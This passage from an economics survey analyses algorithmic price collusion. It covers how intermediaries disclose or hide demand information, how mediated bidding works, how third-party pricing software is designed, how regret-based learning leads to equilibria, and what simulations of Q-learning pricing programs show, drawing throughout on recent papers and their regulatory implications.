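While both charge 10, each seller earns an average of 10 per period, so a price war costs it 10δ/(1 − δ) in present value. If the sellers can see demand before they set prices, undercutting is most tempting in a boom, when it earns 30 instead of 15. The threat of a price war deters undercutting only if the loss is at least as large as this extra 15, which requires 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 15, or δ ≥ 0.6.

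Now suppose that only a data provider sees demand and doesn't share it. Sellers can't tell good periods from bad, so the gain they expect from undercutting is an average over both. A seller that undercuts expects to earn 20 instead of 10, so the condition becomes 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.5.

Sellers who see demand can charge the full monopoly price in every period only if δ is at least 0.6. If δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, they can still collude partially by lowering their price in booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. With δ = 0.55, they can charge 10 when demand is low but only 5.24 when it is high, and their joint profit averages 12.9. With demand hidden, they charge 10 throughout and average 20. A regulator who published the demand figure would therefore cut the boom price almost in half.

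### How much to hide

Hiding demand costs the sellers nothing in this example because the monopoly price never changes. If it changed, uninformed sellers would sometimes charge the wrong price, so a cartel's agent would want to hide some information and reveal the rest. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) works out which information the agent should hide.

In the main model, n firms sell an identical good every period and can see each other's past prices. Demand varies independently from one period to the next, and only an intermediary observes it. The intermediary sends all the firms the same signal, using a rule they know, and aims to maximise their joint profit. By assumption, profit at any given price rises linearly with the strength of demand, so the firms need to know only the expected strength.

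Let V be the firms' average joint profit per period. If they try to earn Π together this period, a firm that undercuts takes all of Π instead of Π/n, but loses V/n in every later period. Undercutting does not pay as long as

Π ≤ δV / [(1 − δ)(n − 1)].

This caps what the firms can earn in any one period. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the intermediary's best rule is "upper censorship", which reveals demand when it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. The firms then charge the monopoly price for the demand they expect. When some censorship is needed, the intermediary sets the cutoff so that monopoly profit at the average demand above the cutoff equals the cap.

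Below the cap, information helps the firms match their price to demand. Above it, knowing that demand is stronger only makes undercutting more tempting. The intermediary could recommend a lower price in booms, but the firms earn more if it sends the same signal in the strongest periods as in moderately strong ones, so that they never learn how much they could gain by undercutting.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell a − p units in total at price p, where a is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20, and δ is about 0.555. Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulas then give these prices:

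| Demand (a) | Single monopolist | Firms see demand | Cartel's agent hides demand above 14 | Regulator reveals only whether demand exceeds 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Average joint profit | 58.3 | 51.5 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| Average consumer surplus | 29 | 47 | 30 | 49 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The cartel's agent gets the two firms almost all the profit of a monopolist by hiding strong demand from them. At a demand of 15, they charge even more than a monopolist would, because they can't tell that demand is only moderately strong. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest looking for this pattern in real markets, with a single high price most of the time and lower, more variable prices when demand is weak.

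The last column serves the opposite aim. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that with this kind of demand, the best signal for consumers reveals only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. The cutoff of 16 is an illustration, not the exact optimum. When the firms learn that demand is high, they have to lower their price. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) also treats a third party's disclosure rules as a possible way to regulate pricing algorithms.

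Some results depend on the market. If products differ, the agent may do best to hide a middle range of demand and reveal the highest levels. If strong periods tend to follow one another, it reveals less after a strong period, when firms are already optimistic. Giving the agent a more accurate forecast hurts consumers when the strength of linear demand is uncertain, but helps them when production costs are uncertain.

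Human cartels have also withheld information from their members. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a Japanese bidding ring, the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative, whose director collected the project plans for its largest job from the invited bidders. The members understood that this would make it harder for other firms to estimate the job's cost, and therefore harder to defect. In a European graphite cartel, representatives passed around a calculator and each secretly added their own firm's sales, so everyone learned the total but not any other firm's figure.

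### Hiding the price itself

An intermediary can also use private messages to keep sellers from knowing what price they would have to beat. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) studies auctions in which firms bid for a contract and the lowest bidder wins at the price it bid. Everyone knows the firms' costs. A mediator recommends bids and can penalise firms that disobey, for example by recommending competitive bids in later auctions.

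Suppose two firms could do a job at no cost, the buyer would pay up to 50, and the mediator's penalty is worth 20. If the chosen winner always bids the same amount, the other firm can bid slightly less, take nearly the whole amount and accept the penalty. The winning bid therefore can't be higher than 20.

The mediator can raise the average winning bid to 30 by tossing a coin. It tells the chosen winner to bid either 20 or 40, with equal chance, and always tells the other firm to bid just above 40. The other firm could bid just under 40 and win half the time, or bid just under 20 and win every time. Either way it would gain about 20 on average, which is not worth a penalty of 20. The chosen winner could gain 20 by bidding 40 when told to bid 20, but the penalty would cancel that gain.

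The scheme works only if the mediator can see every bid. If the buyer announced only the winner's name, the chosen winner could bid 40 every time without being caught. The other firm could also try bidding just under 40, since it would pay the penalty only if it won. Ortner and colleagues find more generally that a cartel's maximum earnings rise with the size of the penalty and the amount of bid information the auction discloses. So a public buyer that publishes all the bids to show its honesty may also help a cartel police its members.

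Secrecy is harder to keep in a shop or on a website, where a seller can look up its rival's price before setting its own. Sugaya and Wolitzky give this as one reason for considering only public signals and predictable prices, although they note that private signals can achieve more.

### A vendor that sells software to rivals

A company that sells pricing software may care about its fees rather than its clients' joint profit. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models a vendor that can see how demand varies between parts of a market, while its clients cannot. Firms decide separately whether to buy the software and whether to use the prices it recommends. In this model, the vendor makes prices respond more strongly to demand than competing firms would on their own, but it doesn't raise average prices above the competitive level.

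The linear market from earlier sections illustrates why. Suppose each of many firms sells a − 2p + r units at no cost, where p is its own price, r is its rivals' average price, and a is 9 in half the neighbourhoods and 15 in the other half. Firms that can't tell the neighbourhoods apart charge 4 everywhere and earn an average profit of 32. If all of them could tell, competition would lead to prices of 3 and 5 and an average profit of 34.

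A firm will pay no more for the software than the extra profit it earns by using it when its rivals also use it. If the vendor raised the average price to 6, a client could earn at most 38.25. A firm that refused the software could earn more, 40.5, by undercutting the clients with a price of 4.5 everywhere, so no firm would pay anything for the software.

If the vendor recommends prices of 2.5 and 5.5, which still average 4, a client earns 34.25. A firm without the software earns 32, so the vendor can charge up to 2.25, compared with 2 if it recommended the competitive prices of 3 and 5. Before the fee, the profit-gain index is only about 0.06.

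These prices assume that clients always follow the recommendations, but each client would rather charge about 5.13 than the recommended 5.5 in strong neighbourhoods, and about 2.88 than the recommended 2.5 in weak ones. In Harrington and Ortner's full model, the vendor gets clients to comply by threatening to stop serving those that don't. The more patient its clients are, the more strongly it can make prices respond to demand. The paper discloses that a defendant in private litigation involving a data analytics company had retained Harrington.

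The result might not hold for every vendor. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington argues that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices even without its clients' knowledge. The prediction also depends on whether firms coordinate their adoption of the software, as Harrington (2024) shows in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing*. If they decide independently, users and non-users charge the same on average. If they coordinate, users charge more on average than non-users, and users' prices rise as more firms adopt.

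A platform that takes a percentage of sellers' revenue has a different objective from the cartel's agent, which does better by withholding some information. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2024 model by Hickok in which such a platform does best by revealing everything it knows.

A vendor can also let one client's data affect another client's price. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) compares algorithms that can respond to changes in a rival's demand with algorithms that cannot. Sharing makes prices more sensitive to both sellers' demand and more closely correlated. These effects, and the loss to consumers, are larger when one vendor designs the algorithms for all the sellers. Sharing raises total welfare if sellers design their algorithms independently but lowers it if a common vendor designs them. A ban on all data sharing would therefore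 prevent some benefits as well as harm.

*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about sharing occupancy data. In its model, sharing intensifies competition because firms respond to their actual situation instead of an average of possible ones. When occupancy is high, firms also have little room for each other's customers, so they have less to gain from colluding. The two papers model different kinds of data and different markets, and neither settles what sharing would do in a market with features of both.

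### Getting honest data from sellers

Often the sellers hold the useful data. A seller can misreport its data and then disobey the recommendation it receives, so the designer has to deter both at once. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, analyse this problem for firms that compete once with differentiated products, when the mediator has no data of its own.

If firms' private data are about their costs and demand is linear, no mediator can improve on the outcome without communication. A firm with high costs charges a high price, so its rivals would charge more if they knew its costs. But firms with low costs gain most when rivals charge more, because they make a larger margin on each extra sale. Low-cost firms would therefore have the strongest reason to report high costs, and the mediator would learn nothing from the reports.

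If the private data are about demand, the mediator can sometimes get firms to report them honestly. Every firm wants its rivals to charge more, so every firm is tempted to report strong demand. The mediator can reward a report of weak demand only with information. In Dai and Merotto's scheme, if all the firms report weak demand, the mediator sometimes announces this. Only a firm that reported weak demand learns something about its rivals from whether the announcement comes, because a report of strong demand rules the announcement out.

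This reward is enough only if the weakest possible demand is far below average. In the two-firm linear market, if each firm has its own demand a, with an average of 12, the lowest possible a must be below 2.4. Even then, the firms' average price doesn't rise. They gain by adapting better to one another's demand, and the mediator has no punishments to support a higher price.

Firms' honesty is much less of a problem if they decide whether to give the mediator access before they know what their data will show. Dai and Merotto find that the mediator can then achieve the same total profit as if it knew everything from the start. Pricing software that reads bookings or rents directly from clients' records is closer to this arrangement than to a survey, so it may allow some coordination that a trade association could not achieve by asking for figures.

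Sellers may also disagree about how to divide the benefits of sharing. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (2020) designs a mediator that gives competitors a reason to join and to follow its recommendations. In the two-player case, if one player has to receive more than half of the total benefit, the mediator gives that player all the pooled information and sometimes withholds the best recommendation from the other. If both always received the best recommendation, they would split the benefit equally. A large seller might therefore join only if the designer keeps its smaller rival partly uninformed.

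### Steering programs that learn

All these results assume sellers who can work out their best response. A program that learns by trial and error might settle on a different outcome. Steering means using signals, small payments or both to guide such programs towards a chosen outcome while they learn.

The two sellers each serve the north or the south of a city, earning 6 if they choose different districts and 2 if they choose the same one. A mediator wants seller 1 in the north and seller 2 in the south. It promises to pay seller 1 an extra 5 whenever both go north, and seller 2 an extra 5 whenever both go south. If seller 2 goes north, seller 1 now earns 7 in the north and 6 in the south. If seller 2 goes south, seller 1 earns 6 in the north and 2 in the south. North is therefore better for seller 1 whatever seller 2 does, and south is better for seller 2 by the same reasoning. Once both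 programs have learned this, they choose different districts and the mediator pays nothing.

How much the mediator pays during the learning period depends on the programs' external regret, which is how much better a program would have done by always taking the action that turned out best overall. Each time seller 1 goes south, its regret rises by at least 1. If each program's regret is at most 200 after 10,000 rounds, each has gone to the wrong district at most 200 times. The mediator then owes each seller at most 1,000, or 0.1 per round. With many learning methods, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

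To steer programs towards a correlated equilibrium, the mediator also has to send recommendations, and the programs have to take them as inputs and learn a response to each one. The mediator can promise to compensate a program that obeys when its rival doesn't. It may need to add a small bonus where a program would earn the same by obeying as by disobeying, which is the case for the seller told to hold back in the first section's private scheme.

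Small payments can't sustain an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. In the linear market with a = 12, a firm charging the monopoly price could earn 4.5 more by undercutting its rival. If the programs maximize only current-round profit, the mediator would have to pay each firm at least 4.5 every round. Collusion earns each firm only 4 more than competition, so the firms could not fund these payments from it. A mediator that could fine firms for undercutting would have a much cheaper tool, because firms deterred by a fine never pay it. Without such payments or fines, the programs themselves would have to learn to punish undercutting.

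### What the designer has to know

To check obedience, a designer needs to know what each seller could earn by disobeying, how patient it is and what it already knows. In the example with buyers for 1 or 3 units, suppose δ is 0.55 and a seller buys a separate forecast. If that forecast ever makes it more than about 72% sure of high demand, undercutting will be more profitable than obeying, even though the data provider has revealed nothing. A designer with an outdated estimate of the sellers' patience could also wrongly expect them to obey.

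A cartel's agent could learn some of this by watching which recommendations its clients override, but a regulator would usually have less information. In the same example, publishing demand lowers prices only if δ is at least 0.5 and below 0.6. Below that range the sellers cannot collude, and above it they can charge the monopoly price even when everyone sees demand. The regulator would also have to know whether the uncertainty was mainly about demand or costs, since Sugaya and Wolitzky find that better information can affect consumers in opposite ways in the two cases.

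## Theory of learning: whether algorithms reach correlated outcomes by themselves

Two pricing programs that receive no outside signal can still end up with correlated prices. Each learns from profits that depend on what the other did, so their shared history can act as a correlation device. Suppose that, in alternating spells, recent profits lead both programs to charge a high price with probability 0.9 for half the rounds and 0.1 for the other half. Within any round, the two draws are independent. But over the whole record, both charge the high price in 41% of rounds, compared with 25% for two unrelated programs that each charge it half the time.

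A history can even reproduce a mediator's private scheme. Here are four days from the hold-back-or-flood game:

| Day | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 6, 6 |
| 2 | Holds back | Floods | 2, 7 |
| 3 | Holds back | Holds back | 6, 6 |
| 4 | Floods | Holds back | 7, 2 |

Drawing one of these days at random and telling each seller its own action for that day would reproduce the scheme from the first section, which is worth 5.25 to each seller. Looking back, neither seller would have earned more by replacing one action with the other every time it chose it. Seller 1 earned a total of 14 on the three days it held back, and would also have earned 14 by flooding on all three. On the day it flooded, it earned 7, and would have earned 6 by holding back.

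### Regret and equilibrium

Regret turns this kind of looking back into a measure. Let aₜ be a player's action in round t, sₜ its rivals' actions and u its payoff. Over T rounds, the player's average regret is

external regret = max over a of (1/T) Σ [u(a, sₜ) − u(aₜ, sₜ)]

swap regret = max over f of (1/T) Σ [u(f(aₜ), sₜ) − u(aₜ, sₜ)].

Here a is one fixed action, and f is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it unchanged. Swap regret is at least as large as external regret because f can replace every action with the same one.

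Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the frequencies of past play form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player has positive external regret, and a correlated equilibrium if no player has positive swap regret. This follows because a player's average payoff over past rounds equals the expected payoff in a round drawn at random, so the regret and equilibrium conditions are the same inequality. Hartline credits Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) with showing that simple learning procedures reach correlated equilibrium in these frequencies. The result concerns long-run frequencies, so the programs' prices may never settle, and it does not determine which equilibrium the frequencies approach.

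A simple method called multiplicative weights achieves low external regret. It gives each price a weight and picks prices with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it raises each weight according to what that price would have earned in the round. With k prices, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, a suitable version has expected external regret of at most 2h√(ln k / n). For 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3.3% of h.

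A program can achieve low swap regret by running one copy of such a learner for each price, with each copy handling the rounds in which its price comes up. The guarantee is weaker for the same amount of data, at about 13% of h.

### Why the type of regret matters for prices

In the linear market from earlier sections, low external regret is enough to produce competition. If each firm's external regret is at most 0.01 per round, the firms' prices are typically within about 0.14 of the competitive price of 4. This follows from the earlier calculation of what firms lose by departing from that price.

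Other kinds of demand allow a very different result. Suppose two sellers have no costs and every buyer must buy from one of them, so there is no outside option. In a logit duopoly of this kind, a seller charging p against a rival's r attracts a share 1/(1 + e^(p−r)) of buyers and earns p/(1 + e^(p−r)). The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1. There is no monopoly price, because two sellers that raised their prices together would never lose a customer.

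Now suppose both sellers charge 3 for three days and 9 on the fourth, then repeat the pattern.

| Seller 1's prices, with seller 2 at 3, 3, 3, 9 | Average daily profit |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 9 (actual) | 2.25 |
| Always 2 | 1.60 |
| Always 3 | 1.87 |
| Always 7 | 1.64 |
| Always 9 | 1.14 |
| 3, 3, 3, 7 | 2.67 |

The best single price, about 3.15, would have earned 1.88, less than the pattern did, so external regret is negative. A low price gives up profit on the expensive day, and a high price sells almost nothing on the other three. But swap regret is large, because charging 7 instead of 9 would have raised the average profit to 2.67. A seller charging 9 can infer from its own price that its rival is also charging 9. Swap regret includes the profit lost by not using that information, which external regret leaves out.

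Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that patterns of this kind exist for any target price above the competitive one. They construct a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both sellers always charge at least the target. The sellers usually charge the target and occasionally a much higher price, with the frequencies chosen so that both kinds of round contribute equally to profit.

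Some learning programs with low external regret can therefore sustain these prices. For example, two programs could follow a shared calendar that sets a price of 9 every fourth day, and each could switch to multiplicative weights if its regret rose above a small allowance. They would collude with each other while keeping the usual regret guarantee against any rival.

Ordinary programs may never find such a pattern. Nisan and Zerah ran two standard methods, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, for a million rounds with 15 possible prices. Both settled at the competitive price in the standard test market, where buyers can choose not to buy. So their theorem shows that low external regret doesn't guarantee competition in the logit market, but it doesn't predict that low-regret programs will collude there.

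### Learners that abandon losing prices

Nisan and Zerah also identify a property that does guarantee competition in this kind of market. They call a price δ-dominated if some other price would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of past rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε above zero, there is some δ above zero such that it eventually charges δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of its rounds. Such a learner almost stops charging prices that have nearly always been worse than some particular alternative.

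Suppose the sellers in the logit market can charge 1, 1.5, 2 and so on up to 5. A price of 4.5 earns more than 5 whatever the rival charges (2.80 instead of 2.50 against a rival at 5, for example), so both learners give up 5. Once 5 has become rare, 4 earns more than 4.5 in nearly every round, so they give up 4.5 as well. The same happens to 4, 3.5 and 3. The process stops at 2.5, because cutting to 2 against a rival at 2.5 earns 1.245 instead of 1.25. The learners also give up 1 and 1.5, because slightly higher prices always earn more, which leaves only 2 and 2.5.

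Nisan and Zerah prove that for two identical sellers with logit demand, with or without an outside option, every surviving price lies within two grid steps of the competitive price. The fraction of rounds in which domination-avoiding learners charge any other price shrinks to zero. The pattern of 3, 3, 3, 9 fails the test because a price of 8.5 would have earned more than a price of 9 on all four days.

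Many standard methods belong to this class:

- fictitious play, which responds optimally to the rivals' past frequencies
- multiplicative weights
- follow the perturbed leader
- every method that guarantees low swap regret.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the grid had steps of 0.01, cutting the price from 5 to 4.99 would gain only about 0.0075 against a rival at 5, and the learners would have to abandon hundreds of prices one after another.

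### Adding a shared signal

A common signal with finitely many possible values does not change this result. Suppose each seller runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding learner for each value of a published index. Nisan and Zerah prove that the combined program is still domination-avoiding.

To see why, suppose the index is high on a quarter of days, and 9 has matched or beaten 8.5 on at most 1% of all days. Even if all those exceptions fell on high-index days, they would make up at most 4% of those days. The copy that handles high readings therefore also has strong evidence against 9. A reading could be too rare to provide that evidence, but then it would have little effect on average behaviour.

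So a sunspot cannot make such learners collude, even if both can see it. Each may happen to charge more when the index is high, but a slightly lower price would have earned more on those days, and the learners eventually move to it. If the index contained real information about demand, the same argument would apply separately to each reading. Prices would follow the index, at roughly the competitive level for each state of demand.

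The context can also be the rivals' last prices, so remembering those prices is not enough for collusion if the program uses them only to raise its profit in the current round.

### Why foresighted learners escape

Q-learning, the method used in the best-known simulations of algorithmic collusion, scores each action by the profit it earns now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. In the linear market, suppose both firms are charging 6 and the rival plays grim trigger, charging 4 forever after any cut. With δ = 0.9, a Q-learner that has learned this assigns a value of 360 to staying at 6 and 328.5 to cutting to 4.5, so it stays at 6.

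A domination-avoiding learner in the same position would find that 4.5 had done better than 6 in every past round and would abandon 6. Nisan and Zerah compare such learners to children who cannot wait for a second marshmallow. They consider this the main limitation of their result, since a clever enough agent would accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

A shared signal can at most move learning programs that care only about current profit among the equilibria of a single round. Programs that look ahead could use it to agree on when to raise prices or how long to punish, as the firms do in the section on game theory. Nisan and Zerah's theorem does not cover programs that look ahead.

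### Whether learning creates valuable information

If a shared history can coordinate rivals, a regulator might want algorithms that learn without creating any useful correlation. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) ask whether such algorithms are possible in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if every player could earn just as much by choosing one fixed action while the others followed the equilibrium. A player may then learn something about its rivals from its recommended actions, but nothing that raises its payoff.

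Every Nash equilibrium has this property, but so do some other correlated equilibria. In the hold-back-or-flood game, a seller that always flooded against the private scheme would earn 7 · 3/4 = 5.25, the same as it earns by obeying, so the private scheme is information-value-free. The public coin toss does not have the property, because each seller earns 4.5 on average by following it and would earn only 4 from the best fixed action, holding back. Yet the private scheme gives the sellers more, so the value of information in this sense is a poor measure of how much rivals gain from coordinating.

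An information-value-free equilibrium is easy to compute for two players if all the payoffs are known. A computer can try every possible pair of best fixed actions, one for each player, and solve a linear program for each pair. With 20 prices per player, that means 400 linear programs, and at least one must have a solution because a Nash equilibrium always exists.

Learning one is much harder. Hartline and colleagues illustrate the problem with a player who has three actions and faces an environment that changes halfway through.

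| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Over 1,000 rounds, no fixed action earns more than 0 in total. But a learner that always keeps its swap regret at or below zero must play action 1 throughout the first half, earning 250, because it can't know that a change is coming. In the second half it can play action 1 at most 250 more times, because beyond that it would have done better by replacing every play of action 1 with action 3. It can't play action 3 in the second half, because action 2 would have been better. So it plays action 2 at least 250 times and finishes with a total of at least 250.

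The learner beat every fixed action by at least 0.25 per round because it switched actions when the environment changed, which correlated its behaviour with the environment. In the full proof, the environment is another program that shifts gradually between actions with nearly equal payoffs, as multiplicative weights and several other standard methods do. For any learner that has no swap regret against such an opponent, Hartline and colleagues construct games in which play stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium.

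Hartline and colleagues conclude that learning a correlated equilibrium unavoidably generates valuable information between rivals, so a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also ban useful competitive learning. The mathematics supports a narrower claim than this may suggest, because "information" here means that a player's own actions predict its rival's. That is very different from a vendor passing one client's confidential sales figures to another. The proof also uses games built for the purpose, which they acknowledge may not be representative. In Nisan and Zerah's duopoly, learners with low swap regret end up close to the competitive price, where neither can learn much from its own choices.

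Anagnostides and Zheng (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, strengthen the result for games with many players. Finding even an approximate information-value-free correlated equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do in general. In the worst case, the number of payoffs an algorithm must look up grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power it has.

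Their proof uses a guessing game in which one player, the guesser, tries to match a number chosen by another player and loses the square of its error. If the guesser does best by following its recommendations, each recommendation must be close to the number the guesser should expect, given that recommendation. If the recommendations are also worthless, that expected number can hardly change from one recommendation to the next. The recommendations therefore barely vary, and the players act almost independently, as in a Nash equilibrium.

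But these difficulties concern correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides and Zheng point out that some standard learners with low external regret efficiently reach an information-value-free *coarse* correlated equilibrium. These learners include follow-the-regularised-leader methods, such as multiplicative weights, which are also domination-avoiding. Algorithms can therefore learn without generating valuable information if they aren't required to have low swap regret. This matters because Hartline and other researchers have proposed audits based on swap regret.

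### How memory affects which equilibrium learners reach

Programs that look ahead can sustain many outcomes, from competition to near-monopoly. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies which of these outcomes survive when learners repeatedly test their beliefs. It applies the analysis to firms that choose quantities, not prices.

Each firm starts with a belief about how its rivals respond to the public history. It chooses a nearly optimal strategy for that belief and follows it for a long block of rounds. It may then test the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally explores by drawing a new one. In the simplest version, it explores with probability ξ^V, where ξ is a small number and V is the discounted profit the firm expects,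 so firms that expect higher profits explore less.

Suppose ξ = 0.01. One arrangement gives two firms values of 1 and 3, so they explore with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 after passing a test. Another gives both a value of 2, so each explores with probability 0.0001. If both firms test after every block, exploration disturbs the first arrangement about once in 100 blocks and the second about once in 5,000. The second therefore lasts about 50 times as long, although the total value is the same. Wang and Wu prove that as exploration and testing errors become rare, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the worst-off firm's expected value as high as possible. A designer can influence which arrangements last by making one firm's program explore more readily at a given profit, because the lasting arrangements will then be those that satisfy that firm.

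Firms can base their actions on the last L public signals, each a noisy report of every firm's output. Wang and Wu prove that increasing L never lowers the worst-off firm's expected value in the outcomes that survive. A program that uses six signals can do everything a program that uses five can, by ignoring the oldest. A longer memory therefore adds possible equilibria without removing any, and the learning process picks the best for the worst-off firm. A longer memory may also have no effect, and actual profits could fall slightly because beliefs are only approximately correct.

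If firms are patient enough, remember enough and receive accurate enough signals, suitable learning settings ensure that every surviving outcome gives the worst-off firm more than the competitive benchmark. For identical firms, profits can come close to the monopoly level. The proof relies on temporary punishment. In the earlier example, undercutting raises a firm's profit from 10 to 18 for one round, and each round of punishment lowers it from 10 to 5. One round of punishment is therefore too little to deter undercutting. With perfect signals, two rounds are enough if 5δ + 5δ² ≥ 8, or δ ≥ 0.86. In Wang and Wu's scheme, the firms must remember a suspicious signal for as long as the punishment lasts.

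Wang and Wu's conclusion that collusion is "inevitable" under these conditions depends largely on how they built the learners. The firms count future profits, explore less when they earn more, and change strategy only between coordinated blocks. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the method also needs a model of the market and repeated restarts, and that it becomes impractical as memory grows. With ten possible signals, there are 100,000 possible histories of five signals. Nisan and Zerah's learners can have the same finite memory and still compete, because they don't count future profits.

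### Where real pricing agents may not fit the theory

Many of these results assume full feedback, meaning that a program learns after each round what every price would have earned. A real seller usually sees only the profit from the price it charged. Methods exist for this case, but they learn more slowly. With 15 prices, a bound that Hartline gives for one of them falls to 5% of the largest possible payoff after about 112,000 price changes. That many changes would take 78 days at one a minute and 308 years at one a day. Learning may be much faster in practice than this worst-case bound implies, but a program that has not yet learned what is most profitable can charge high prices by mistake, like the memoryless programs in the first section.

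The assumption that there are finitely many contexts is also demanding. A price index reported to two decimal places may rarely repeat, and a language model that reads market news may never see the same text twice. Such an agent can't run a separate learner for each reading, so it has to generalise across readings, and the theorem about finite contexts no longer applies. Costs, demand and competitors also change while the programs are learning, whereas the equilibrium results assume the same game in every round.

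The convergence result also requires every seller to use a domination-avoiding program. In the linear market, suppose one firm commits to charging 4.29 while the other learns its best reply, 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive level of 4. The first firm earns 32.14 and the second 33.15, compared with 32 each under competition. The second firm's program is working as intended, and the first firm has made no threat. The gain is small here, but Hartline reports that a strategic rival can manipulate programs with low external regret to earn more than it could by committing to any single strategy, while programs with low swap regret prevent this.

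## Simulations: pricing and trading algorithms that move together

In the best-known simulation of algorithmic collusion, Calvano and colleagues (2020) set Q-learning programs against each other in the standard test market from the first section, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The programs had no common signal, and each could base its price only on what both sellers had charged in the previous round. Later simulations come closer to a shared signal, either because the programs' price experiments coincide or because traders all watch one market price.

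### The standard test bed

Each of two sellers chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The previous round's prices can therefore form 225 different pairs. For each pair, a program keeps a score for every price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 scores in all. After each round, it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

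new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit + δ · best score after the new pair).

The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. A program begins by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest scores. A session ends once both programs' preferred responses to every pair have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The profit-gain index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the combination.

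To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let it choose freely again. When both programs had settled at 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in response, however large the forced cut was. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs went lower still in the next round, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

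The programs also competed when, in theory, they should. With δ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 0.12 of that. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little more than the grid could account for.

Later work has reproduced the high prices that Calvano and colleagues found more easily than the punishments that sustained them. Wu and Zeevi (2026) note in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that many papers have added numerical evidence of supracompetitive prices, although most of the theory leaves out random noise in demand. But in most of Frick's simulations, described in the first section, the punishment was too weak to make undercutting unprofitable.

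The original study provides little evidence about common signals. In one variation, demand rose and fell at random, which lowered the index from 0.85 to 0.80, or to 0.70 with larger swings. But the programs set their prices without seeing the level of demand, so the variation did not test a shared forecast. Adding a forecast with ten possible readings would increase the number of each program's scores from 3,375 to 33,750, and the program would need much more experience to learn them all.

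### Price experiments that coincide

A program can also overprice because it ignores its rival. In the linear market from earlier sections, each firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. Suppose one firm tries prices of 4 and 6 to learn about its demand. If the rival stays at 4, the firm's sales drop from 8 units to 4 when it raises its price, but if the rival runs the same test on the same days, they drop only from 8 to 6.

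In the second case, the firm appears to lose 2 units of sales when it raises its price, although it would lose 4 if it raised its price alone. A straight line through those sales gives a demand of 12 − p. The price that maximises p(12 − p) is 6, which is the monopoly price.

Weaker correlation has a smaller effect. Let ρ be the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise when the firm's own price rises by 1. If ρ is the same for both firms, then under Wu and Zeevi's equation for sellers that ignore their rivals, both end up charging 12/(3 − ρ). This is 4 when ρ is 0, 4.8 when it is 0.5 and 6 when it is 1. If the two prices tend to move in opposite directions, both firms charge less than the competitive price.

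Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, credit Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) with showing that programs can reach high prices together without information about their rivals. Hansen, Misra and Pai gave each seller an upper-confidence-bound program, which favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. The result was sensitive to random noise in profits, because noise gives two programs different records for the same prices and makes their experiments less likely to coincide.

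In Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers estimate demand from past sales, charge the price that looks best, and keep learning by adding small random changes to it. If the sellers ignore each other and their random changes fade away, average prices can settle at many different levels. In simulations where both sellers' changes faded at the same rate, most of these levels were above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices stayed close to the competitive price. If neither seller ever stops experimenting, prices converge to the competitive price.

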